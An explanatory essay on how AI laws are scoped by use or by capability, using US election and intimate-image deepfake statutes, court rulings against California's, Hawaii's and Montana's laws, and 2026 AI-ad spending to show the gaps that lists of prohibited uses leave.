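# AI Rules That List Prohibited Uses: The Gaps They Leave and What They Imply for Frontier Models

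## Rules scoped by use and rules scoped by capability

Laws about artificial intelligence (AI) usually bind only some systems and people, and legislatures have mostly set that scope in one of two ways. A use-based rule applies only when someone uses AI in a setting or for a purpose that the rule names, such as election advertising, intimate images or automated phone calls. A capability-based rule applies because of what a system can do, regardless of how anyone uses it.

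Much of the law on deepfakes (realistic synthetic or altered audio, images or video of a real person saying or doing something they did not) is scoped by use. Governments now face the same choice between scoping rules by use and by capability for frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. The deepfake statutes provide some evidence of what a list of uses covers and what it misses.

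### What brings a system within a rule

Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, written soon after the European Commission proposed an AI law in 2021, groups a legislature's options for scoping AI rules by how a system is made, what people use it for, and what it can do. San Francisco and Boston wrote use-based rules when they banned official use of facial recognition for law enforcement. Neither ban covers the same kind of software when people use it to unlock a phone.

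The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a capability-based rule that puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities". A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that regulators judge whether a model has these capabilities with technical tools such as benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They don't have to show that a customer has used the model dangerously. The Act also contains use-based rules, such as bans on certain kinds of scraping of facial images.

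Capability is hard to measure, and developers generally cannot measure it until they have finished training the model. Lawmakers therefore often use a compute threshold as a substitute, setting an amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 treats a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) used the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Toner and Fist, summing up a series of expert workshops in 2023, gave two reasons for using training compute: it tracks ability closely among models of a given type, and it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

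A capability threshold, by contrast, is a stated level of ability at which extra duties or safeguards begin. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written such thresholds into their safety frameworks, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), and crossing one triggers stronger security and tighter controls on release.

Use-based rules are much more common than capability-based ones. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws, guidance, strategies and pending bills of twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found 127 AI prohibitions. Ninety forbid a use, 24 a capability and thirteen an outcome. About half of the use-based prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability-based ones, and none of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. The count is better evidence of how jurisdictions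 draft rules than of how much each kind of rule restrains anyone. It gives a voluntary ethics charter the same weight as a criminal statute, and a few jurisdictions account for much of it. The EU, Brazil and Taiwan wrote more than half of the use-based prohibitions, and the United Arab Emirates wrote ten of the capability-based ones.

The two kinds of rule also apply at different times. An evaluator can test for a capability before a developer releases a model, as Schwab and colleagues note, but authorities can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it.

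Rules scoped by use and rules scoped by capability have nearly the same effect on a product with one job, since a credit-scoring program, for example, can do little except score credit. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that a general-purpose model has no single purpose. People use it for hiring, children's stories and legal drafting, so a list of uses covers only those its drafters thought of, while a rule about the model itself has to rely almost entirely on technical properties.

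### Elements, and how courts read them

A prohibition consists of elements, conditions that must all hold before it applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) gives witness bribery as an example. To convict, federal prosecutors must prove three elements beyond a reasonable doubt: that a person was to be a witness under oath at a specific proceeding, that the defendant gave, offered or promised that person something of value, and that the defendant did so intending to influence the testimony or keep the witness away.

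Each condition a drafter adds to a rule excludes some cases. A statute might forbid distributing an AI-generated video of a candidate within sixty days of an election with intent to mislead voters. It would not cover a forged phone recording, because that is not a video, or a forged video of an election official announcing the wrong polling hours, because the official is not a candidate. Nor would it cover a video distributed sixty-one days before the vote, or one distributed by a prankster who only wanted clicks.

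Each condition added to the statute can reduce the share of harmful cases it covers but never raise it. If each of the four conditions (medium, person, timing, intent) held in 80 percent of harmful cases, independently of the others, the statute would cover 0.8⁴ of them, or about 41 percent. A fifth such condition would lower that to 33 percent. In real cases the conditions tend to occur together, so the drop is smaller.

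Alternative criteria have the opposite effect. The version of California's Senate Bill 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models above a compute threshold *or* models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those above it. The final version, which the governor vetoed later that year, dropped the alternative and covered only models that were above the compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* interprets the May version as a way to avoid missing powerful models that need little compute, and the final version as a way to avoid covering cheap models that use a lot of it.

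Courts then tend to read criminal elements narrowly. *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (Sidhu, 2025), a review for the US Congress, describes the rule of lenity, under which courts favor the defendant when an ambiguous criminal statute has two plausible readings. Lenity is only one of the tools that lead judges to narrow readings. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court considered bump stocks, accessories that let a semiautomatic rifle mimic the fire of an automatic one. Federal law defines a machinegun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". The Court reasoned that a shooter with a bump stock must also keep pushing forward on the front grip, so one element of the definition was not met. The regulator therefore could not treat the devices as machineguns, even though the gunfire had a similar effect.

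Drafters sometimes try to close gaps in a list with a catch-all clause, which extends it to unlisted items that share some property or purpose. A court may read such a clause narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in *Fischer v. United States* (2024). The statute listed ways of tampering with evidence and then punished anyone who "otherwise" obstructed an official proceeding. Prosecutors used the clause to charge people accused of trying to disrupt the certification of the 2020 presidential election. The Court held that the preceding list limited the clause to acts affecting the integrity or availability of evidence.

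This does not hold everywhere. In 1864, Oregon told its courts to read the criminal code by the "fair import" of its terms instead of strictly, and *State Anti-Lenity Statutes and Judicial Resistance* counts ten states or territories with nearly identical provisions by the early 1900s. Brown (2025) writes in *New Grounds for Lenity* that judges apply different interpretive rules to criminal statutes and to statutes that authorise regulation. Judges may therefore read a ban that carries prison time more narrowly than a regulatory rule with similar wording.

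### Underinclusive and overinclusive rules

A rule is underinclusive if it misses conduct that causes the harm it is meant to prevent, and overinclusive if it covers conduct that does not cause that harm. One definition can be both, and Schuett found examples among proposed definitions of AI. A law that defines AI as a machine able to achieve its goals would cover game-playing programs, which need no regulation, but not a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians.

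Courts have read the federal computer-crime statute narrowly, partly because they fear it would cover too much. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a law-enforcement database for reasons unrelated to police work. The government argued that using a computer for a forbidden purpose was a federal crime. The Supreme Court observed that this reading would also make criminals of employees who checked personal email on a work computer, and it confined the statute to people who access files or areas that are off limits to them.

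Both terms describe how well a rule fits its own purpose. The imaginary election statute is underinclusive when it misses the forged phone recording, because the recording misleads voters just as a video would. Missing a fake celebrity endorsement of a cryptocurrency does not make it underinclusive, because the statute was never meant to stop such endorsements. Whether some other law forbids the endorsement is a question about the legal system as a whole, which critics of lists sometimes confuse with whether the statute is underinclusive.

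Neither way of setting scope avoids these faults. Schuett judges that use-based definitions seldom cover too much but can cover too little, because systems used in the same setting carry different risks. Capability-based definitions do both. For example, a vending machine and an industrial robot can each move physical objects, but only the robot poses much danger. Schuett rates capability-based definitions as better at keeping up with technical change, since new uses keep appearing. These are one scholar's judgments from before ChatGPT.

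### Three things that people call a gap

Much of what an AI statute misses is already illegal, because general laws on fraud, identity theft, defamation and consumer protection apply whether or not AI is involved. In *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, Ferraro (2026) gave a US Senate committee the adage "if it is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI." Someone who clones a grandson's voice to steal his grandmother's savings commits the same fraud as someone who imitates the voice without AI. General law has limits too, since each offense or claim has its own elements to prove, but no one can tell how much a missing AI rule matters without first checking what general law covers.

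The word "gap" covers three different problems. The simplest is a coverage gap, in which no law forbids the conduct. After *Cargill*, possessing a bump stock was no offence under the federal machinegun ban, and the direct remedy is new legislation. But an omission from one rule does not prove a coverage gap, because another law may forbid the conduct. For example, a swindler who poses as somebody's son is already committing fraud, even though the 2024 impersonation rule from the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, covers only posing as a business or a government body. The agency has proposed extending that rule to people who pose as a specific individual.

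An enforcement gap exists where a law forbids the conduct but the authorities cannot reach the defendant. Ferraro describes how criminals drew an employee of a British multinational into a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and others, and obtained $25.6 million in fifteen transfers. This is already a crime, but it is hard to find the people responsible and bring them to court. Ferraro notes that AI-assisted romance scams are often run on an industrial scale by rings based overseas. Longer sentences do little about defendants whom nobody can arrest, which limits what to expect from proposals such as the AI Fraud Deterrence Act. That bill would raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI, according to *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2025). Provisions for detection are often missing too, with 56 percent of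 the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected containing nothing about who would notice a breach.

The remaining problem, which might be called a toolmaker gap, is that the law binds the person who misuses a tool but not the company that made it or the platform that carried the result. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, traces this gap to the difference between primary liability, which falls on whoever commits a crime, and secondary liability, which falls on those who help. A helper is generally guilty only if they meant the crime to succeed, which is hard to prove against the maker of a product with many lawful uses.

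Two American prosecutions show roughly when a company is criminally liable for its customers' crimes. Executives of the classified-advertising site Backpage were convicted after prosecutors alleged that staff had edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and had coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. FedEx was charged with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but the Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had served the pharmacies on the same terms as its other customers. A company that sells voice cloning to everyone on the same terms looks, at first glance, more like FedEx. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), when it refused to hold social media platforms liable for aiding terrorism merely because terrorists had used them. Prosecutors can also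 argue that a manufacturer recklessly ignored a known danger, as Indiana's did against Ford over fuel-tank fires in the Pinto, but the jury acquitted Ford.

A legislature can avoid the problem of intent by placing a duty directly on the developer, such as testing a model for specified dangers. Few legislatures outside the United States and China have done so. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI across the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, bind the model's developer.

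## Why legislatures write lists of uses

American legislatures have mostly regulated deceptive forgeries of real people through separate laws for different settings, rather than one law that covers every setting. A bill about one familiar harm is easier to pass, and the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, makes a broad restriction harder to defend in court.

### Which bills become law

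State legislatures have introduced more than 400 bills on deepfakes and other synthetic media since 2019, according to CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, a University of Denver analysis with data to April 2026. About 130 of them concern elections and about 40 concern intimate images. A larger, more varied group covers fraud, defamation, commercial impersonation and other matters, and CAID reports that these bills become law less often.

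CAID attributes the difference to how much new work a bill requires from a legislature. For intimate images, drafters can extend an existing law on harassment or revenge pornography, and the victim is easy to identify. Election bills similarly fit into campaign-finance law. Members of both parties can support an election bill without taking a position on AI regulation as a whole. Alabama, Oregon and Wisconsin all passed such laws in the same legislative cycle. A bill on synthetic media in general tends to stall because it may need a new regulatory system.

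The counts are rough. CAID sorted bills by keywords in their titles, so an election bill with an uninformative title is missing from the 130 and may be in the general group. CAID publishes enactment rates by what bills would do, such as regulate or set up a study, but not by topic, and these rates look far too low. Its table shows about 23 enacted bills in all, while Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* counted 64 new deepfake laws in 2025 alone by July 10. CAID also found no bills in Indiana or Michigan, although *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details* (Goldberg, 2025) discusses election deepfake laws in both.

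Ballotpedia's figures nevertheless support CAID's ranking of topics. By January 2026, 46 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes and 28 had laws on political ones. In 2025 these were the two most common subjects of new deepfake laws, ahead of fraud and property rights.

Legislators also have a personal stake in election deepfakes. Goldberg studied ten state laws enacted in 2024 or earlier and found that lawmakers feared false words attributed to them would damage their reputations and chances of re-election, though they gave more attention to false information reaching voters. But a politician can probably imagine being targeted by a fake campaign video more easily than being scammed.

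One video can add urgency to pending bills. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", released a mock campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it. On September 17 he signed two election deepfake bills that were already before the legislature, and Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. AB 2839 restricted what people could distribute, and AB 2655 put duties on online platforms.

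### How courts test a limit on speech

A court first asks whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. Election deepfake laws are content-based because they cover a forged video of a candidate but not a similar video of an actor. The court then asks whether the speech belongs to one of the few categories that the First Amendment has traditionally left unprotected, such as defamation and fraud. Speech does not lose protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honors.

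Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws that restrict protected speech. The state must show a compelling interest, which is a goal important enough to warrant restricting speech at all. The law must also be narrowly tailored, so that it restricts little speech that doesn't threaten the goal. Finally, it must be the least restrictive means, so it fails if the state could reach the same goal while restricting less speech. The state must show that a less restrictive alternative would not work, not just that it would be slower or more expensive. In practice the last two requirements overlap, because judges treat an overlooked alternative as a sign of poor tailoring.

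Suppose a state wants to stop fake recordings from sending voters to the polls on the wrong day. The goal is compelling, but a ban on all AI-generated election content would not be narrowly tailored, because it would also cover jokes about candidates. A ban on false statements about when and where to vote would be much narrower, though a judge might still ask why the state couldn't just publicize the right date.

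### What courts did with the election laws

Under AB 2839, almost anyone who received deceptive election content could sue over it. Kohls challenged the law alongside the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who posts political content. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024. He ruled for the challengers in August 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025).

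Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing robocalls that imitated President Biden and urged New Hampshire voters not to vote. But he found that the law was not narrowly tailored to that interest. It covered content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects, even if it didn't fool or hurt anyone, and people with a real injury could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer, often large enough to fill the screen, which Mendez wrote "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because the state's lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video. His order stops California from enforcing the law against the three plaintiffs and doesn't mention anyone else.

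AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content that users reported, failed on a different ground. X Corp. and the video site Rumble argued that Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post, overrides the state law. Mendez agreed, reasoning that taking down or labelling a post is the kind of publishing decision Section 230 protects. The judgment, which Ballotpedia quotes, leaves the platforms' constitutional claims undecided, so the case does not show how narrowly a state must define a deepfake. A shorter list of uses would not have saved AB 2655, because the problem was that it bound platforms.

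California asked a federal appeals court in January 2026 to reinstate AB 2655, and the challengers filed their opposition in March, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. In August 2026, Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* still listed California among the states where a court had permanently blocked an election deepfake law. Axios attributed the outcome to the First Amendment, but that is correct only for AB 2839.

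The Babylon Bee also sued Hawaii, and Judge Shanlyn Park struck down that state's law on January 30, 2026. The law punished people who distributed deceptive political ads without a disclaimer in reckless disregard of the *risk* of harming a candidate or changing votes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on a legal blog, reproduces much of her reasoning. She wrote that defamation and fraud typically require actual harm, while a risk is speculative. Experts for both sides agreed that teaching voters to spot fakes would help, and the state's expert objected mainly to the expense. Hawaii also conceded that much of what it had banned was already defamation, and it offered no evidence that existing laws were inadequate. Park also found the law vague. In August, Axios listed the law as permanently blocked.

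The most recent ruling came from Montana on September 16, 2026. A political committee, Accountability in State Government, had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photos of candidates in its flyers, and three candidates complained to the state's campaign regulator. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the court found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. The ruling is preliminary and protects only the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. It let them run the ads they had planned for the general election, Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

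Minnesota has kept its 2023 law, which makes it a crime to share deepfakes meant to influence an election. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to grant Kohls and a state representative, Mary Franson, an injunction, citing the 16 months Franson had waited after the law's enactment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In a separate case brought by X, a judge put the company's constitutional claims on hold during that appeal, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains. In December 2025, the judge denied X's request for a ruling because X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. These decisions depended on who sued and when, so they don't show that the law is constitutional. Axios counted the law among those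 in effect in August.

### Whether gaps are the price of surviving review

A defender of narrow laws could argue that courts will uphold only statutes with gaps. The rulings do give drafters reasons to add conditions. Mendez suggested limiting AB 2839 to speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or to plainly checkable falsehoods such as a wrong voting date. He also suggested letting only injured candidates sue. Goldberg recommends applying the law only in the 60 days before the vote. AB 2839 applied from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it, which could cover almost a whole year once special elections and primaries were added. Free speech concerns also led Louisiana's governor to veto two bills.

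The price can be high, since a law confined to false voting dates and places would miss nearly every fake video of a candidate.

Narrow drafting has not reliably saved a law. Goldberg ranked Hawaii's law among the narrowest in the content it covered, because it applied only to political advertisements. According to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, Montana's applied for 60 days before certain elections. Goldberg recommended the same length. Judges blocked both laws, while Minnesota's, which forbids deceptive election deepfakes even when they carry a disclaimer, is still in force. The Hawaii and Montana decisions show that a state can accept the gaps a narrow law leaves and still have the law blocked. But there are too few rulings to say that narrowness makes no difference, especially as the decisions against California, Hawaii and Montana on free-speech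 grounds all come from trial judges, whose rulings don't bind other courts.

Some limits added to the laws' legal problems. AB 2839 covered fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones. Mendez called this viewpoint discrimination, which can invalidate a law even if it covers only unprotected speech. He also objected that candidates and broadcasters could post deceptive content with a disclaimer while other speakers could not. Montana's law was similarly one-sided, requiring disclaimers on *negative* political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Covering flattering fakes as well would have made these laws more even-handed, but it would also have restricted more speech.

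Existing law creates another problem for drafters. A judge can treat a new statute as unnecessary where a defamation suit is already available, and can find that it goes beyond the traditional exceptions where no suit is available because nobody has yet suffered harm. Both arguments appear in the California and Hawaii rulings. A state might overcome them by proving that ordinary lawsuits come too late to help a candidate, but neither state persuaded the judge that the alternatives would fail.

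Courts can also count a law's omissions against it. California proposed dropping the type-size rule from AB 2839's satire disclaimer to save that part of the law. Mendez answered that the remainder would be underinclusive, because parodists would have to label their work while people trying to deceive voters would not. Such an omission casts doubt on whether the state is pursuing its stated goal. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors partly because the state had not restricted other violent media.

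The underinclusiveness objection has limits. Mendez cited *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) for it, but in that case the Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule against judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money. The Court reasoned that a state need not deal with every part of a problem at once. A legislature can therefore start with the most pressing cases, but its law is vulnerable to challenge if it regulates milder cases and leaves out worse ones.

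Constitutional pressure gives legislatures a reason to require intent, actual harm or closeness to an election, but it does not explain why, on CAID's account, bills on fraud pass less often. Legislatures have the most constitutional freedom when they regulate plain fraud, because the First Amendment does not protect it. The exceptions to free speech usually involve "specific or tangible harm" or "a material benefit to the speaker", according to an appeals court ruling that Mendez quoted, and a scam that uses a cloned voice normally involves both. Broader likeness bills raise harder questions because they can also affect films and parody. Politics, along with a belief that ordinary fraud law is enough, is a likelier explanation for why fraud bills pass less often.

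The losing states turned to laws that aren't specific to elections rather than trying again with a narrower election law. Axios reports that California is now relying on its AI Transparency Act, which requires disclosure of AI-generated images and took partial effect on August 3, 2026. Hawaii passed a law in July against using deepfakes in advertisements without the consent of the person shown.

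## Election deepfakes and what the statutes leave out

By mid-2026, 31 states had enacted laws on election deepfakes. Twenty-nine of the laws were in effect in August, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures published by Axios. The other two, California's and Hawaii's, were blocked. Many of the rest are new. *Regulating AI in Political Media*, WashU Law's table of the statutes, lists Nevada's and Vermont's laws as taking effect in 2026, and Louisiana and Maryland passed theirs in May and June. The November 2026 midterms were therefore the first big test for several states' laws.

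### How many states ban labelled deepfakes

Nearly all of these laws let a campaign run a deepfake of its opponent as long as the ad carries a label. In a June 2026 report, NCSL counted 28 states that require disclosure and only three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) that prohibit certain deepfakes even when labelled. Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, cites these figures in *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (Kansas Press Association, 2026).

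MultiState also lists Oregon as a state with a ban, which is probably wrong. The Montana Legislature's *5.5 Regulating AI Elections Examples Memo Attachments* describes Oregon's 2024 law as a disclaimer requirement backed by civil penalties. In early 2025, when twenty states had election deepfake laws, the R Street Institute, a think tank, listed only Texas and Minnesota as banning the content outright. Oregon could have tightened its law since then, but NCSL's later count does not include it among the states with bans.

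### What the forgery is made of, and when it appears

*Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) compared eighteen of the statutes as they stood in January 2025. Most covered still images, audio and video. Texas's 2019 law covered only videos made with intent to deceive that seem to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality". Idaho's and Wisconsin's laws covered video and audio but not still images.

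Whether a state's AI law applies to a political ad can depend on the ad's medium. *Republican-backed PAC accused of violating Washington AI ad law* (Santos, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Democrats in Washington state accused a Republican-backed political committee of breaking the state's AI law with a mailer. The mailer shows Michael Shepard, a candidate for the state senate, burning a hole in someone's pants. Washington's statute covers images, but nobody could have brought the complaint under the Texas, Idaho or Wisconsin wording, because the picture was on paper.

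Of the eighteen statutes Larkin compared, all but those of Texas, Minnesota and New York also refer to a particular tool or method. Utah's, for example, applies to content that generative AI "substantially produced". An editor who splices real footage until a candidate seems to admit a crime may do as much damage without using any AI. Minnesota's definition covers any tool but requires the fake to depend mainly on technical means, which leaves out impersonation by a skilled human mimic.

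Timing limits vary just as much. Texas's law applies for 30 days before an election, and Colorado's for 60 days before a primary and 90 before a general election. MultiState's July 2026 survey confirms both and finds that 90 days is the most common period. Maryland's law applies all year. The blocked laws had the two longest windows in Larkin's comparison. California's opened 120 days before the vote, and Hawaii's ran from February of an election year to the general election.

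For the election on November 3, 2026, a 90-day window opened on August 5 and a 30-day window on October 4. Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic nominee for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint against the incumbent, Dan Patrick, over two AI attack ads. Freemon and Dial (2026) reported it in *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick* on September 22, 42 days before the election. If the complaint relies on the 2019 deepfake law, Patrick can easily answer that anything his campaign had shown by then ran before the 30-day window opened. That defense would not cover running the same ads again after October 4.

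The argument for restricting election deepfakes only during a set period before the vote is that fakes do most harm when there is no time left to correct them, and that a short restriction burdens less speech. But a fake that spreads before that period, in August for example, can still be circulating in October, and a law that covers only the act of distribution may not address copies that stay online or what people remember.

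### Whom it shows, and what its maker intended

Louisiana's June 2026 law requires a clear warning on certain print, online and broadcast ads that falsely depict a candidate and urge people to vote for or against one. It does not cover candidates for federal office, so it requires no warning on a fabricated video of someone running for Congress.

That exclusion leaves out some of the most expensive races. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an ad that the Republican Ken Paxton ran in the 2026 Texas US Senate race. In it, an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives a made-up speech about God and gender. Louisiana's statute would not cover the same ad in a US Senate race there, and no federal law requires a label either.

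A separate Louisiana law, passed in May 2026, requires callers to disclose at the start of some campaign calls that AI is reproducing a public figure's voice. It defines the protected group differently, since a public figure need not be a candidate. The state's ethics board can impose fines of up to $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

Campaigns can also get around laws that cover only depictions of real people. Suppose a campaign generates a businessman who does not exist and has him say on camera that he paid the candidate a bribe. The Texas and Delaware definitions both require a real person, so neither would cover the video, though it might persuade as many voters as a forged confession by the candidate. Wisconsin's law would cover it because that law applies to any audio or video communication that contains synthetic media and is meant to influence voting, but the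 law therefore also applies to an ad with an AI-generated sunrise.

Maryland's law of May 2026, which took effect on June 1, appears to be the broadest of all. It covers images, audio and video, any digital tool, and any person falsely depicted in a way that looks or sounds genuine. Labelling the deepfake is no defence. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly or recklessly made, used or spread the deepfake to produce materially false information, with an intent such as influencing how someone votes. They must also prove actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, but the law does not define harm. According to the Kansas Press Association's article, misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically meet this requirement. A court could decide that a vote cast on false information harms the voter, or that the legislature meant something more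 concrete, such as being kept from the polls, in which case the ban would miss most fake videos of candidates.

Along with the ban, Maryland requires its top election administrator to publicly correct misinformation that has been credibly reported, and allows the administrator to ask courts to order its removal. Both provisions cover misinformation about voting procedures, results and rights, but not false claims about candidates. The administrator cannot use the removal power against online services that host other people's posts.

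Intent requirements elsewhere are simpler. Minnesota's law requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, and New Mexico's requires an intent to change how people vote by misleading them. Both should be easy to prove against a campaign, but they are harder to prove against a prankster who doesn't care who wins.

### Realism and labels

Thirteen of the eighteen statutes Larkin compared cover only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. Minnesota's requires the fake to be "so realistic" that such a person would take it for the individual's real speech or conduct. This condition excludes cartoons and obvious jokes, which makes the laws easier to defend in court.

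A realism test also assumes that a fake does harm only if people believe it is real. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, told Rogelberg that voters may be influenced by the misinformation in an ad even when they recognise it as AI. The Talarico ad may work this way. Few viewers will think that he really used a crayon on a Bible, but some may come away with a belief about his religious views. *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026) describes Michigan ads that show a fist fight between candidates and a possible attack by tractor. A realism test could excuse scenes like these because they are absurd.

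For realistic fakes, the most important condition in most states is the label. Colorado requires the label to be at least as large as the largest other text on screen, and the file's metadata to record the tool used and the time of creation. New Hampshire requires the label on an audio recording to be spoken at the start and end, and every two minutes in between if the recording is longer than two minutes. Idaho bans synthetic media in campaign communications but gives a defence to anyone who included a label, which in practice is nearly the same as requiring one.

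A label tells viewers how the content was made, but not whether its accusation is true. A campaign that wants voters to think its opponent took a bribe can therefore obey the law by labeling a fake video of the opponent confessing. Voters seem to want more than labels. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a 2026 poll of likely voters by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, in which 95 percent called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said.

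There is some evidence that labels make people less likely to believe misleading AI-generated posts. The Kansas Press Association's article cites a 2025 study that found this effect in two experiments with 7,579 Americans, which tested warnings on misleading AI-generated images. But warnings that said only that the content was AI-generated, which is roughly what most election statutes require, did little to change people's willingness to share it or otherwise engage with it. Another study found that people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, which the article treats as a sign that labels can also cast doubt on accurate information. Neither study measured whether labels affected how people voted.

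### One fabricated confession in several states

In a hypothetical race for state office, a candidate tries to win the November 3, 2026 election by releasing a realistic AI-generated recording in which the opponent admits to taking a bribe. Nothing like it happened. The table shows how three deepfake statutes would treat different versions of this scenario.

| Version of the confession | Texas | Colorado | Maryland |
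|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled video, October 20 | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited if the state proves harm |
| The same video with a full label | Prohibited | Allowed | Prohibited if the state proves harm |
| Unlabelled video, September 20 | Not covered | Prohibited | Prohibited if the state proves harm |
| Unlabelled video, July 20 | Not covered | Not covered | Prohibited if the state proves harm |
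| Unlabelled audio, October 20 | Not covered | Prohibited | Prohibited if the state proves harm |

The opponent can avoid the Texas law by releasing the video a month earlier or by releasing only the audio. Neither change helps in Colorado in September or October, but a large enough label makes the video lawful there on any date. Even the two "prohibited" entries for Texas are open to dispute, because a defendant could argue that a prominent label disproves any intent to deceive, or that a candidate who is only talking is not performing "an action".

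Louisiana requires a warning on a deepfake video of a candidate for governor taking an envelope of cash, but not if the candidate is running for the US Senate. The Idaho and Wisconsin definitions would not cover a still picture of the same scene, whenever it appeared.

"Not covered" here refers only to the deepfake statute. Falsely accusing someone of taking a bribe is a standard example of defamation, and the candidate could sue over any of these versions, labelled or not. The omissions are therefore not strictly coverage gaps. The candidate mainly loses speed, since fourteen of the eighteen statutes Larkin compared allow a court order against the content, while a defamation suit will usually outlast the campaign.

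The statutes also limit who can enforce them. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that in most states the candidates shown can sue whoever paid for the ad. In a few states, including Maryland, only the state can enforce the law. If prosecutors there decline to bring the fabricated confession case, the candidate cannot sue under the deepfake law.

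### What happened in 2024 and 2026

Larkin found no apparent prosecutions under these laws in the 2024 elections and called them "largely symbolic". The best-known fake of that cycle, the New Hampshire call that imitated President Biden, led to charges under other laws. But the lack of prosecutions is weak evidence that the statutes fail, because many were only months old and there may have been little to prosecute. The Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle.

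Far more political ads used AI in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project's first count, in May, found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. By September 4 it had found at least 164, with nearly $80 million spent, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Sixty-nine percent of those ads, accounting for 78 percent of the spending, had no AI disclaimer. By October 11 the count had reached 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending. Greenwood reports that the ads had run in 34 states and that 27 percent of them had a disclaimer.

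The unlabelled 70 percent cannot be read as a rate of lawbreaking, because the count includes any use of AI, such as a generated handshake in place of stock footage, and most statutes require no label for that. Some ads will also have run in states with no such law, before a statute's window opened, or in federal races that a statute excludes. The count also does not measure how many voters an ad misled.

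The total is also too low, as the project acknowledges, because its staff can list only the ads they notice. They follow news reports, search for ads with AI disclaimers and look for signs of AI in the ads they already track. Searching for disclaimers makes labelled ads easier to find, so the true share without a label could be higher. It could also be lower, because reporters are more likely to write about an unlabelled fake than a labelled one.

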